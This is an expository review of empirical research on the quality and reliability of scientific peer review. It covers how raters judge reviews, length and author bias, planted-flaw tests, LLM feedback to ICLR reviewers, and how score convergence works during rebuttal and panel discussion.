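Medical journals have studied this question for longer, and some of their results are much better. Feurer, Becker and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating peer reviews. Pilot testing of a grading instrument*, had three graders score 41 reviews. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement comparable to the reliabilities above, was 0.84. In 1999 Susan van Rooyen, Nick Black and Fiona Godlee published the Review Quality Instrument, a questionnaire developed for the British Medical Journal. According to Superchi, González and colleagues (2019), in *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, its raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.83. (Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that nearly match.)

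Reviewers of journal manuscripts agree far less than raters of reviews did in the early medical studies. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* (Parmanne, Laajava and colleagues, 2023) found a kappa of 0.12 between two reviewers' recommendations at the Finnish Medical Journal. Taken at face value, this gap suggests that critiques are much easier to judge than the work.

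But agreement has been lower in later use. Superchi and colleagues report that when two editors used a revised version of the Review Quality Instrument in a trial at the British Medical Journal, their agreement on individual questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.67. *A prospective study on an innovative online forum for peer reviewing* (2017) reports that two assessors at a surgical journal, using very similar questions, reached kappas of only 0.06 to 0.33.

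The differences may partly reflect how well the raters had coordinated. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors* also used the Review Quality Instrument, but its two raters compared notes after the first 20 pairs of reviews and resolved their major differences so that they would agree more closely on the rest. The NeurIPS evaluators were thousands of strangers who shared only a questionnaire. Two people who have worked out a common standard will agree more, even if the standard is not a good one.

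Some published coefficients also seem to describe an average over several raters. For the Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery, Superchi and colleagues list intraclass correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 for ten of 11 manuscripts and −4.5 for the other. A coefficient for a single rater can't normally fall that low, so these probably describe the editors' average score. At NeurIPS, averaging ten area chairs' evaluations would raise reliability from 0.34 for one chair to 0.84.

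Raters using the medical instruments also give credit for features anyone can see. Feurer and colleagues' graders could award 14 points, including three for submitting the review on time, one for the grade sheet and one for etiquette. Raters using the Review Quality Instrument score whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, from "not at all" to "discussed extensively". They can do this without knowing whether the discussion is accurate. Superchi and colleagues found 24 such instruments in biomedicine, none of which defined quality. Of the 18 with more than one question, 11 included a question about how detailed or thorough the review was, but only one included a question about its comments on statistical methods.

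At the surgical journal, the assessors agreed least on whether reviewers had substantiated their comments, which is the question closest to whether the objections hold up. On 115 conventional reviews, one assessor's scores averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the other's averaged 2.08, with a kappa of 0.06. One assessor being more lenient can't be the whole explanation, because on another 100 reviews from an open online forum the averages were much closer, at 1.46 and 1.63, and the kappa was still 0.06.

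## What sways ratings of reviews, and whether they detect good ones

Padding a review with empty text raises its ratings, and authors give higher ratings to reviews that favour their papers. Ratings still contain some information about merit. At a medical journal, reviewers whom editors rated highly found twice as many planted flaws as those with low ratings.

### Padded reviews

If longer reviews get better ratings, they may really be better. To test whether length alone has an effect, Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial as part of their NeurIPS 2022 study. They chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random and lengthened it by hand without adding content. They inserted introductory filler, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the multiple-choice scores as sentences. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

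One of the original reviews criticizes a paper for comparing its method only with closely related ones. The padded version makes the same criticism in the same words, but introduces it as "the third and final con that I will point out".

The 458 evaluators were all external reviewers, so they had not seen the original reviews before. Each rated one review, in either its original or its padded version, chosen at random. Goldberg and colleagues did not tell them the study was about length. About 23 people rated each version of each review.

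The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals 3.73. A random rating of a padded review had a 64% chance of being higher than a random rating of its original, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). The padded reviews also scored higher on all four criteria.

| | Scale | Gain from padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
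| Overall score | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Substantiation | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 57% |

The effect on coverage may be large because the questionnaire asked whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and a review that writes out its scores at least mentions all three. But this can't explain why evaluators found the padded reviews better supported, since the padding contained no new evidence.

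Among the 124 evaluators who were area chairs, padding raised the overall score by 0.39 points (p = 0.04), compared with 0.58 points among the 334 reviewers. With so few area chairs, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial provides little evidence that area chairs, who judge reviews at conferences, are better than reviewers at ignoring length.

Padding's effect of 0.56 points on a seven-point scale is large compared with the differences in quality between most reviews. In the model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to the other ratings in the study, the part of the score that evaluators share has a variance of 0.581, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raises a review's score by about 0.73 standard deviations of estimated true quality (this calculation isn't in the original paper). If quality follows a normal distribution, this is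 enough to make a median review look like one at the 77th percentile.

The same model explains why the padded version wins only 64% of the time despite such a large bias. The difference between two people's ratings of the same review has a standard deviation of about 1.49 points, because people vary in leniency and personal views. A gain of 0.56 points should then win 65% of the time, close to the observed rate. More evaluators would make the problem worse, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. If 23 people rated each version and a conference compared the averages, the padded version should win about 96% of the time.

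The model would count a shared preference for long reviews as quality, so even its estimate of true quality may contain some of the bias. Some of the agreement between evaluators may also come from this preference.

The trial used only ten reviews, and its confidence intervals allow for the choice of evaluators but not for the choice of reviews. The reviews were all short, and the trial nearly tripled their length. Padding a review that is already long might have less effect or annoy people. Area chairs who know the paper well might also notice more easily that the extra text is empty, but Goldberg and colleagues couldn't test this because those area chairs had already read the real reviews.

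Review length can still be worth considering, since a reviewer who has studied a paper closely usually has more to write about it. It stops being informative if reviewers learn that longer reviews get more credit and pad theirs.

### Authors' ratings of their own reviews

Authors have a reason to dislike reviews that recommend rejection. In the NeurIPS 2022 data, they gave higher ratings to reviews that scored their paper higher, while ratings by area chairs, reviewers and external reviewers showed no strong trend with the score.

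This could have other causes, such as worse reviews from the reviewers who recommended rejection. Goldberg and colleagues therefore compared authors' ratings of matched pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The same author rated both reviews, and both were of the same paper, so the result can't be due to some authors being harsher or some papers being weaker. The longer review could be at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter, which limits the effect of length. To help ensure that the two reviews were about equally good, at least two people other than the paper's authors had to have rated each one, and their average ratings of the two had to be within one point of each other.

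In the 418 pairs that met these conditions, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. The favourable review got the higher rating 82% of the time, again counting ties as half. This gap is two and a half times the effect of padding, or about 1.8 standard deviations of estimated true quality. Among the individual criteria, it was largest for substantiation, at 1.28 points on a five-point scale. So besides expressing disappointment, authors judged the case against their papers to be less well supported.

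The matching is imperfect because an average of two ratings is a noisy measure of quality and the averages could differ by up to a point. But if unfavourable reviews were much worse, the other evaluators should also have rated them lower, and on the whole they didn't.

The possibility that authors were sometimes right is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, a line in the supplementary material may show that Reviewer B's objection to the proof is false. The author would know this and give the review a low mark, while an outside evaluator might find the objection convincing. Matching on outsiders' ratings cannot remove such cases, and reviews that recommend rejection probably contain more objections that could be mistaken. The size of the effect suggests that most of it is bias, but confirming this would require checking whether the objections are correct.

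The ratings had no consequences, so authors weren't trying to punish reviewers or get their papers accepted. An author's honest opinion is still a poor measure of a review's quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which authors found GPT-4's reviews of their papers more helpful than some human reviews. Those authors may have preferred GPT-4's reviews partly because they were longer or kinder.

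### Whether editors' ratings track the flaws reviewers find

It is easier to show that ratings are biased than to show that they are right, because researchers rarely know what a perfect review would contain. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), Boudreau surveys 52 published experiments in working peer-review systems and notes that the experiments do not measure true scientific quality. Researchers can get around this problem by writing a manuscript with deliberate errors and counting how many each reviewer reports.

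*Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts* (Callaham, 1998) compared editors' ratings of reviewers at a medical journal with how many planted flaws those reviewers reported. Over three and a half years, editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5. The journal also sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript containing the flaws, and 124 of them reviewed it. A reviewer's average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

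This is the best evidence that people can recognise good critics without knowing the right answers. The editors gave most of these ratings for ordinary manuscripts, without a list of the errors in them, yet the ratings indicated who would find errors in another manuscript. Neither how often a reviewer recommended acceptance nor how often they agreed with the editor's decisions was a good guide to how many flaws they would find.

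But the correlation is for a reviewer's average rating over about ten reviews, and a single rating is much noisier. Callaham attributes about 20% of the variation in ratings to differences between reviewers. Given that figure, the standard formula for averaging out noise gives a correlation of only about 0.3 between a single rating and the number of flaws the reviewer finds in another manuscript. This is a rough calculation that isn't in the study. An editor might be better at judging how many flaws a review reports in the manuscript it covers.

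Counting planted flaws also measures what a review misses, not whether its objections are true. A reviewer who reported eight real flaws and ten imaginary ones would score higher than one who reported only six real flaws. False objections matter more than missed flaws to someone who has to rule on one objection at a time.

Reviewers who do well in such tests also do well only relative to other reviewers. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites two tests that used papers with deliberate errors. In one, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions. In the other, reviewers found an average of three of the nine major errors. Even the best of several reviews an editor receives may therefore miss most of what is wrong with a paper.

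*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review, questions whether the scales editors routinely use to rate reviews are valid measures of quality. It also points out that editors and reviewers disagree about which parts of a clinical trial report matter most.

### Experienced and novice reviewers

At NeurIPS 2020, area chairs recorded whether each review exceeded, met or failed to meet expectations. These ratings had consequences, since NeurIPS's *AC SACGuidelines* promised free registration to the 8% of reviewers with the highest scores. According to Goldberg and colleagues, reviewers the conference had invited scored no higher than those it had recruited from among the authors, and less experienced reviewers scored slightly higher than more experienced ones.

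ICML 2020 went further and recruited reviewers with little or no record. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked students and recent graduates, nearly all from five American universities, to review one of 19 papers as a test (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, 2021). They invited the best 52 of the 134 who submitted a review to join the conference as reviewers. Only 12% of those invited would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers.

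Area chairs then rated the novices' reviews along with everyone else's, without knowing who was in the experiment. On a scale from 1 to 3, the novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the other reviews 2.08. According to *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, 30% of the novices' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14% of the others.

The novices had already shown that they could write a good review, received mentoring, and handled three papers each, while other reviewers handled about five. Their papers also matched their interests better. With these advantages, they may well have written better reviews than tired experts.

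But the novices also wrote much longer reviews, averaging 4,759 characters compared with 2,858. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that area chairs, who were given no definition of quality, may have judged by length instead. The padding trial shows this is a serious possibility. The published figures imply that ratings of the main pool had a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the novices' lead of 0.18 points was about 0.41 standard deviations. Padding reviews at NeurIPS 2022 raised their ratings by 0.43 standard deviations of a single rating, although the padding added more text than the gap in length between the novices' reviews and the others. On this rough comparison, length bias could explain much of the novices' lead, but probably not all of it.

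The results of both conferences could mean that experience doesn't make people better reviewers, or that area chairs don't notice what experience contributes. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers may be better suited to checking technical details and senior ones to judging a paper's importance. An expert's two-sentence review explaining that the main result has been known for years is very useful to the area chair, but it may look careless. A test with planted flaws could show whether experienced reviewers catch more errors, but neither conference ran one.

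### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

The largest experiment on improving reviews took place at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system of five language-model components that read a paper and a review of it and suggested improvements to the review. The system looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

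Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. The feedback group had 22,467 reviews and the control group had 22,364. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the reviews in the feedback group and skipped the rest, mostly because it classified them as good enough already.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions. They had two AI researchers compare 100 revised reviews with the originals blind, and the researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post by Zou and Thakkar on the conference's blog, describes this result as an improvement in review quality in 89% of cases.

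The 89% describes how people judged successful revisions, not all reviews that received feedback. The 100 pairs came only from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Almost three-quarters of reviewers who received feedback changed nothing of substance. The comparison was also between two versions of the same review, not between the randomised groups. The trial therefore offers no estimate of how much feedback improved the average review.

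The revised reviews were probably also longer, since reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Thakkar and colleagues do not report the lengths of the 100 pairs and did not control for them, so some of the preference may be for length. We can't estimate how much from the padding trial, because different people rated the two versions. Someone who sees both versions side by side may consistently prefer the longer one, even if the difference is slight.

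Some of the published examples are clear improvements. One reviewer had objected only that a set of theorems needed a strong assumption. The revised comment named two earlier papers that had avoided the assumption and asked what prevented the authors from doing the same. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on image classification but not on other visual tasks. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to those tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted in both questions word for word. The authors may find the new comment easier to answer, but the reviewer has contributed no further thought about the paper.

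The system also did little about false objections. It was supposed to point out when a paper already answered a reviewer's complaint, but it rarely did so because Thakkar and colleagues made it quote the relevant passage and skip uncertain cases. Nearly all its suggestions concerned vagueness. A reviewer who followed them could make a mistaken objection more specific and persuasive without correcting it.

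Feedback did change behaviour in the randomised comparison. Reviews in the feedback group grew by 21 words during the review period, compared with 7 in the control group, and authors wrote 6% longer replies to the feedback group. But reviewers' scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Boudreau finds the same pattern across peer-review experiments, which often change what reviewers do but have little effect on their verdicts.

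### Automatic measures and the trend in quality

Human ratings are expensive and hard to collect for reviews from years ago. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic measure instead. It applies the measure to reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing system for language technology conferences, usually using a random sample of 1,000 reviews per venue and year.

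Their score is the average of six measurements. Two measure how much the review contains, using its length and the number of separate points it makes. Two measure whether authors can act on it, using a count of explicit requests and a language model's rating of each criticism. The last two measure whether it refers to specific parts of the paper, using a count of references to sections, figures and the like, and another language model rating.

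Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the median score of reviews at any of the three venues, although many researchers believe that reviews have become worse as conferences have grown. The score rose slightly at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, perhaps too little to matter. The best and worst tenths of reviews showed no consistent decline either.

The score does separate very good reviews from very bad ones. The highest-scoring review, from ICLR 2021, was ten pages long, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. In the lowest-scoring one, the reviewer gave the paper a marginally positive rating and promised to add the text of the review the next day, but never did.

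For less extreme cases, Kuznetsov and colleagues compared their score with human ratings of 100 reviews. The correlation was 0.6 with ratings from an existing dataset and between 0.5 and 0.8 with those of three new raters. This is a respectable result, but the agreement could come from a shared bias toward length, which is one of the score's six measurements and which people rewarded in the padding trial. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that empty text can inflate the length measurement, and they count separate points partly to compensate. They also warn that reviewers could game the score and that conferences shouldn't use it to identify bad reviews.

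None of the six measurements checks whether an objection is true. A reviewer who misreads a proof and cites the exact equation gets full credit for the citation. Language models are good at producing long, specific text with clear requests, so their growing use could keep the score steady or raise it even if reviewers were reading papers less carefully. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not study the causes of the trend, but they say one possible reason their results don't match researchers' complaints is that something they didn't measure has declined. Their data also overrepresent accepted papers at NeurIPS and ARR, which don't publish all their reviews. At ICLR, which does, reviews of accepted and rejected papers had almost the same median score (0.24 and 0.23).

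Another possible explanation is that the share of poor reviews has stayed the same while their number has grown. If one review in ten was poor in both years, ICLR authors received about 4,500 poor reviews in 2025 and 7,600 in 2026.

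## Rebuttal and discussion: what changes when reviewers read each other

After the first reviews are in, reviewers read each other's critiques and the authors' replies, and they can change their scores. They are now judging critiques, both the other reviewers' objections to the paper and the authors' objections to the reviews. Their scores usually end up closer together. But when separate panels discuss the same work, discussion does little to bring the panels' verdicts closer, so reviewers who come to agree have not necessarily moved towards the right answer.

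### How often reviewers change their scores

ICLR publishes its reviews, but a reviewer's new score overwrites the old one. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) saved the original scores from two years and compared them with the final ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both scores | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Score unchanged | 81% | 75% |
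| Score raised | 17% | 23% |
| Score lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Average score, before and after | 4.86, 5.14 | 4.78, 5.15 |
| Average gap between two reviewers of a paper, before and after | 1.46, 1.31 | 1.46, 1.33 |

Reviewers could give a 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The most common change was from 5 to 6, from just below the borderline to just above it. Most reviewers kept their scores, but most papers have four reviews, so many papers had at least one score change. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025) found in *Paper Copilot* that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of ICLR papers in 2025. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that 29.7% of the reviews in its data changed score after the rebuttal, mostly by half a point.

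Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10%, which is only about 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2025 it fell by 48% for papers that the conference chose for talks and by 6% for rejected papers. A paper is more likely to be chosen for a talk if its one sceptical reviewer changes their mind, so the chosen papers will include many where that happened. The difference therefore doesn't show that discussion works better for good papers.

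Small changes in scores can change rankings substantially. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, and nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% by average score before the rebuttal were no longer there afterwards. Few reviewers lowered a score and many raised one, so many of these papers probably fell without losing any points. Area chairs don't have to follow the ranking, so the share of decisions that changed may be higher or lower.

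### Persuasion, conformity and second thoughts

Kargaran and colleagues found that the two best predictors of whether a reviewer would change their score were the reviewer's own first score and the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Reviewers who started low tended to go up, especially if the others had scored the paper higher. Kargaran and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers influence each other, but note that they had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

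A reviewer's score can move toward the other reviewers' scores after a rebuttal for several reasons. Suppose Reviewer B gives a paper with a disputed proof a 3, while Reviewers A and C give it a 6 and an 8. After the rebuttal, B raises the score to 5. The authors may have pointed to the line in the supplementary material that answers B's objection, and B may have checked it. In that case, A and C scored the paper higher because they never made B's mistake, and their scores would predict B's change even if B had not read their reviews.

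Alternatively, Reviewer B may still think that the proof has a gap but not want to hold out against two colleagues, particularly if the area chair is asking for a consensus. Or B may have scored the paper in a hurry and become less harsh on a second look. Unusually low scores are more likely than others to be partly due to chance, so B's score would tend to rise on a second look even if B read neither the rebuttal nor the other reviews.

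Separating these explanations takes an experiment in which some judges see the others' verdicts without the reasons, and some judge again with no new information. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) did this with AI judges, and showing them random verdicts alone reproduced most of their convergence. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment at a machine learning conference.

At ICLR, reviewers raised their scores 13 times as often as they lowered them in 2024, and 17 times as often in 2025. If they had only been moving towards each other's scores, generous reviewers should have lowered theirs about as often as harsh ones raised theirs. Something else must have pushed scores upwards, such as good rebuttals or pressure from authors.

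Other clues suggest that technical corrections were not the main cause. Of the 10,728 reviewer scores that went up in 2025, only 12% came with a change in the soundness score, where one would expect a reviewer to record that a proof was correct after all. Reviewers may not bother to update the secondary scores, though. Kargaran and colleagues also found many changes, mostly increases, within an hour of the conference releasing the reviews. If the timestamps are accurate, authors can hardly have replied by then, so these reviewers were probably reacting to each other.

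### Who speaks first: the ICML 2020 trial

Reviewers may influence each other by following whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested for this at ICML 2020 in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had differing scores. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for 755 of these papers, chosen at random, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the other 789. If reviewers herd, the conference should have accepted more papers in the first group.

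Simply asking a reviewer to speak first would have biased the comparison, because many reviewers never join the discussion. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers posted a message on only 30% of the papers assigned to them. Asking the most positive reviewer to start would therefore have brought more positive reviewers into one group's discussions, and asking the most negative would have brought more negative ones into the other's. Acceptance rates could then have differed even if it made no difference who spoke first.

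To prevent this, Stelmakh and colleagues also asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, but later. The opener had two days before the conference told the other reviewers that the discussion was open. The organisers sent the second request even if the opener had ignored the first, and they sent as many reminders in total to openers as to the reviewers at the other extreme. They told neither the reviewers nor the area chairs about the experiment.

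| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions that the most positive reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions that the most negative reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average first score (1 to 6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Most positive reviewer took part | 79% | 79% |
| Most negative reviewer took part | 87% | 84% |
| Change in openers' average score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
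| Change in all reviewers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in standard deviation of a paper's scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The requests changed who spoke first but not who took part, as intended. The conference accepted slightly fewer papers when the positive reviewer was asked to open, the opposite of what herding predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to +1 percentage points, so the request is unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about a point. The request changed the opener for only about 44% of papers. For those papers, a rough calculation that isn't in the original study suggests that acceptance could have risen by as much as two points.

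Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal in a discussion predicts the group's decision. Stelmakh and colleagues note that in some of those studies, the first speakers chose to speak first. Assertive people may both speak sooner and get their way more often, in which case speaking order would predict the outcome without affecting it.

Reviewers could already read each other's reviews before the discussion, so the opening message rarely told them anything new about where their colleagues stood. The trial therefore did not test whether reviewers influence each other at all. Scores still converged in both groups, with the standard deviation of a paper's scores falling by a fifth from about 1.1. The average score hardly changed, because the reviewers who opened the discussion moved towards the middle and the others moved far enough in the opposite direction to offset them.

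Some of this convergence may come from reviewers' second thoughts, since Stelmakh and colleagues had picked papers on which reviewers disagreed, and some of that disagreement would have been accidental. The average score across all the papers changed very little, but the scores of individual papers could still have moved substantially up or down.

### Seeing only the scores

A grant competition at Harvard Medical School offers more direct evidence that reviewers follow each other. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools to score 47 short research proposals from 1 to 8. After each reviewer in the treatment group recorded a score, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed them an invented range, such as "2–5", and attributed it to other reviewers. The range lay entirely above or below the reviewer's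 own score. Reviewers in the control group saw only their own score again, and both groups could then revise their scores.

Reviewers revised their scores in 47.1% of the 393 reviews in the treatment group and in none of the 30 in the control group. All but one of the revisions moved towards the invented scores, usually by one point. The reviewers had received no arguments and no replies to their criticisms. They were also anonymous to each other, which should have limited social pressure. It made no difference whether the scores supposedly came from life scientists in the reviewer's own area or from data scientists.

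Lane et al. (2022) pooled this competition with a second one. Boudreau reports that reviewers in the combined data moved towards the fabricated scores in 99.7% of cases, but this figure must include reviewers who didn't move. Only two of 761 moved away from them, so the other 759 make up the 99.7%, and in the first competition fewer than half revised their scores at all.

These results are compatible with the ICML trial. Stelmakh and colleagues varied who spoke first among reviewers who could all see each other's opinions, while Teplitskiy and colleagues varied the opinions themselves. Reviewers may be influenced a great deal by their colleagues' scores but very little by the order in which those colleagues speak.

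Moving a score toward other reviewers' scores can also be reasonable. If a reviewer gives a proposal a 6 and learns that three equally competent reviewers gave it a 3, the best estimate of its merit is probably close to the average of all four scores, or 3.75. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that, by this logic, reviewers should almost always have revised their scores, so the reviewers gave the other scores too little weight.

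But this kind of learning doesn't help the panel. If all four reviewers move to 3.75, three of them by less than a point and one by more than two, the panel's average is still 3.75. Anyone with the four original scores could have calculated that average without a discussion. The four final scores contain no more information than the original ones, even though they look like unanimous support for 3.75. To improve the verdict, a discussion has to bring out facts or arguments that the scores don't already reflect.

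Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that reviewers changed low scores less often than high ones: they lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If the same happened at conferences, mistaken objections would survive discussion more often than mistaken praise. However, the reviewers who gave very high and very low scores may have differed in other ways. Among reviewers with middling scores, who were randomly shown either higher or lower scores from others, about half revised in each case. At ICLR, where authors can respond to reviews, nearly all score changes were increases.

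### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Suppose three reviewers give a paper 2, 4 and 6, and after a discussion they give it 3, 4 and 5. The average gap between two reviewers has halved, from 2.67 points to 1.33, but their average score is still 4. Now suppose a second panel gives the same paper 5, 6 and 7, and after a discussion they all settle on 6. Each panel agrees more than it did, but the two panels' average scores are still two points apart.

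If the reviewer who gave a 2 was right that the main proof is wrong, a good discussion would have brought the other scores down towards 2. Settling on a middle score gives that reviewer's discovery no more weight than it had in the original average. To find out whether discussion improves judgments, researchers therefore need to compare panels or know the right answer.

NeurIPS 2021 sent 882 papers to two committees each. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 when the conference released the first reviews and 0.586 at the end. The increase is very small and could be due to chance. If most reviewers kept their scores, as they did at ICLR, the correlation had limited room to change. Still, rebuttal and discussion did little to increase agreement between the two committees' scores.

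Medical researchers found the same thing in a setting where discussion had a much larger effect within each group. Stelmakh and colleagues cite this study, by Hofer et al. (2000), as a reason for their trial. Thirteen physicians read the hospital records of 95 patients with dangerous laboratory results, such as very low potassium. They rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. Pairs of physicians then discussed their differences, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again. The table gives the reliability of their ratings, where 1 is perfect.

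| | Same pair, before | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After discussion, partners agreed much more with each other, but physicians from different pairs agreed hardly more than before. A hospital that looked only at agreement within pairs would have concluded that discussion greatly improved the ratings. Even before discussing a record, partners agreed more than physicians from different pairs, probably because working together had given them similar standards. A similar effect may explain why reviewers on the same NeurIPS committee in 2014 seemed to have more in common than reviewers on different committees.

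The physicians agreed much more about what had caused the problem than about how good the care was. This fits the idea that narrower questions are easier to judge reliably. But discussion added only 0.03 or 0.04 to the agreement between pairs on either question.

Research funders have a practical interest in this because panel meetings are expensive. *Examining the value added by committee discussion* (Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio, 2007) studied committees that award research fellowships. Two members assessed each proposal in depth and presented their reviews to the committee, and after questions every member gave a score. *Studying the Study Section* (Pier et al., 2016) lists this among the studies in which reviewers' scores converged after discussion.

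Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) compared two panels at the Academy of Finland, in an experiment that Boudreau describes in detail. They matched 30 reviewers into pairs by expertise and randomly split each pair between the panels. Both panels judged the same 65 grant proposals. In each panel, two members scored each proposal from 1 to 6, and then the whole panel discussed it and agreed on a score.

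The panels' agreed scores matched each other with a weighted kappa of 0.23. When Fogelholm and colleagues ignored the discussion and averaged each panel's two original scores, the kappa was again 0.23. The averages were also slightly better at predicting which proposals the other panel would consider fundable, with 69.2% agreement compared with 64.6%. The panels' agreed scores differed by at least two points on 26% of proposals, and the averages on 14%. This last comparison favours the averages, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale and makes large differences rarer.

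With only 65 proposals, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.08 to 0.39 for the agreed scores and 0.00 to 0.46 for the averages, so discussion could have moderately helped or harmed reliability. But it clearly didn't make the two panels consistent.

Discussion may sometimes even widen the differences between panels' scores. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) studied panels reviewing applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The title is an example of what they call score calibration talk, in which panel members comment on whether a score fits the reviewer's criticisms. In slides on the study, Carnes and Pier (2017) put agreement within panels at 0.67 and agreement between panels at −0.05, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The more time panels spent on score calibration talk, the more their members'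 scores converged (a correlation of 0.94). When members' scores converged more, scores tended to differ more between panels.

Compromise alone wouldn't have this effect, because it leaves each panel's average unchanged. The panels may have developed their own ideas of what a given score means. A member who hears that a comment is "meaner" than the score learns how this panel uses the scale, which doesn't help them agree with a panel that uses it differently. The panels may also have followed different influential members.

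One exception is a large European grant scheme. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that the scheme's experts agreed closely even before their consensus meetings, so the meetings had little disagreement to resolve. Reviewers tend to like discussion. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), they thought that panels did well at clarifying differences of opinion. They may be right, but a panel can understand why its members disagree and still reach a different verdict from a panel with different members.

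Comparing panels is also an imperfect test of accuracy. Suppose only one of two panels includes a reviewer who spots a false proof, and that reviewer convinces the rest. That panel lowers its score while the other's stays high, so the gap between them widens even though the first panel is now right. Over hundreds of papers, panels should still become more consistent if discussion regularly lets the best-informed reviewer prevail, because both would more often find and accept the same facts. The data from NeurIPS and the hospital records show little sign of this, but they don't rule out that discussion corrects important mistakes on a few papers.

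### Replies that correct mistakes

Rebuttals are more likely than discussion among reviewers to add new information, because authors know the paper best and may have new results. If a line in the supplementary material answers Reviewer B's objection, the authors can quote it, and Reviewer B can check it in a minute. Averaging more reviewers' scores would not remove Reviewer B's mistake, particularly if the other reviewers had all missed the same line.

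Reviewers do seem to respond to the content of rebuttals. Kargaran and colleagues had a language model classify the rebuttals in a sample of 4,000 papers and tested which features went with a higher score. The figures below are coefficients from a statistical model that controls for initial scores, so a positive number means reviewers were more likely to raise their score.

| Feature of the rebuttal | Coefficient for a raised score |
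|---|---|
| Clarification backed by evidence | 0.23 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | 0.19 |
| Promise of future changes | 0.09 |
| Evasive stance | −0.10 |
| Details of the method | −0.15 |
| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 |

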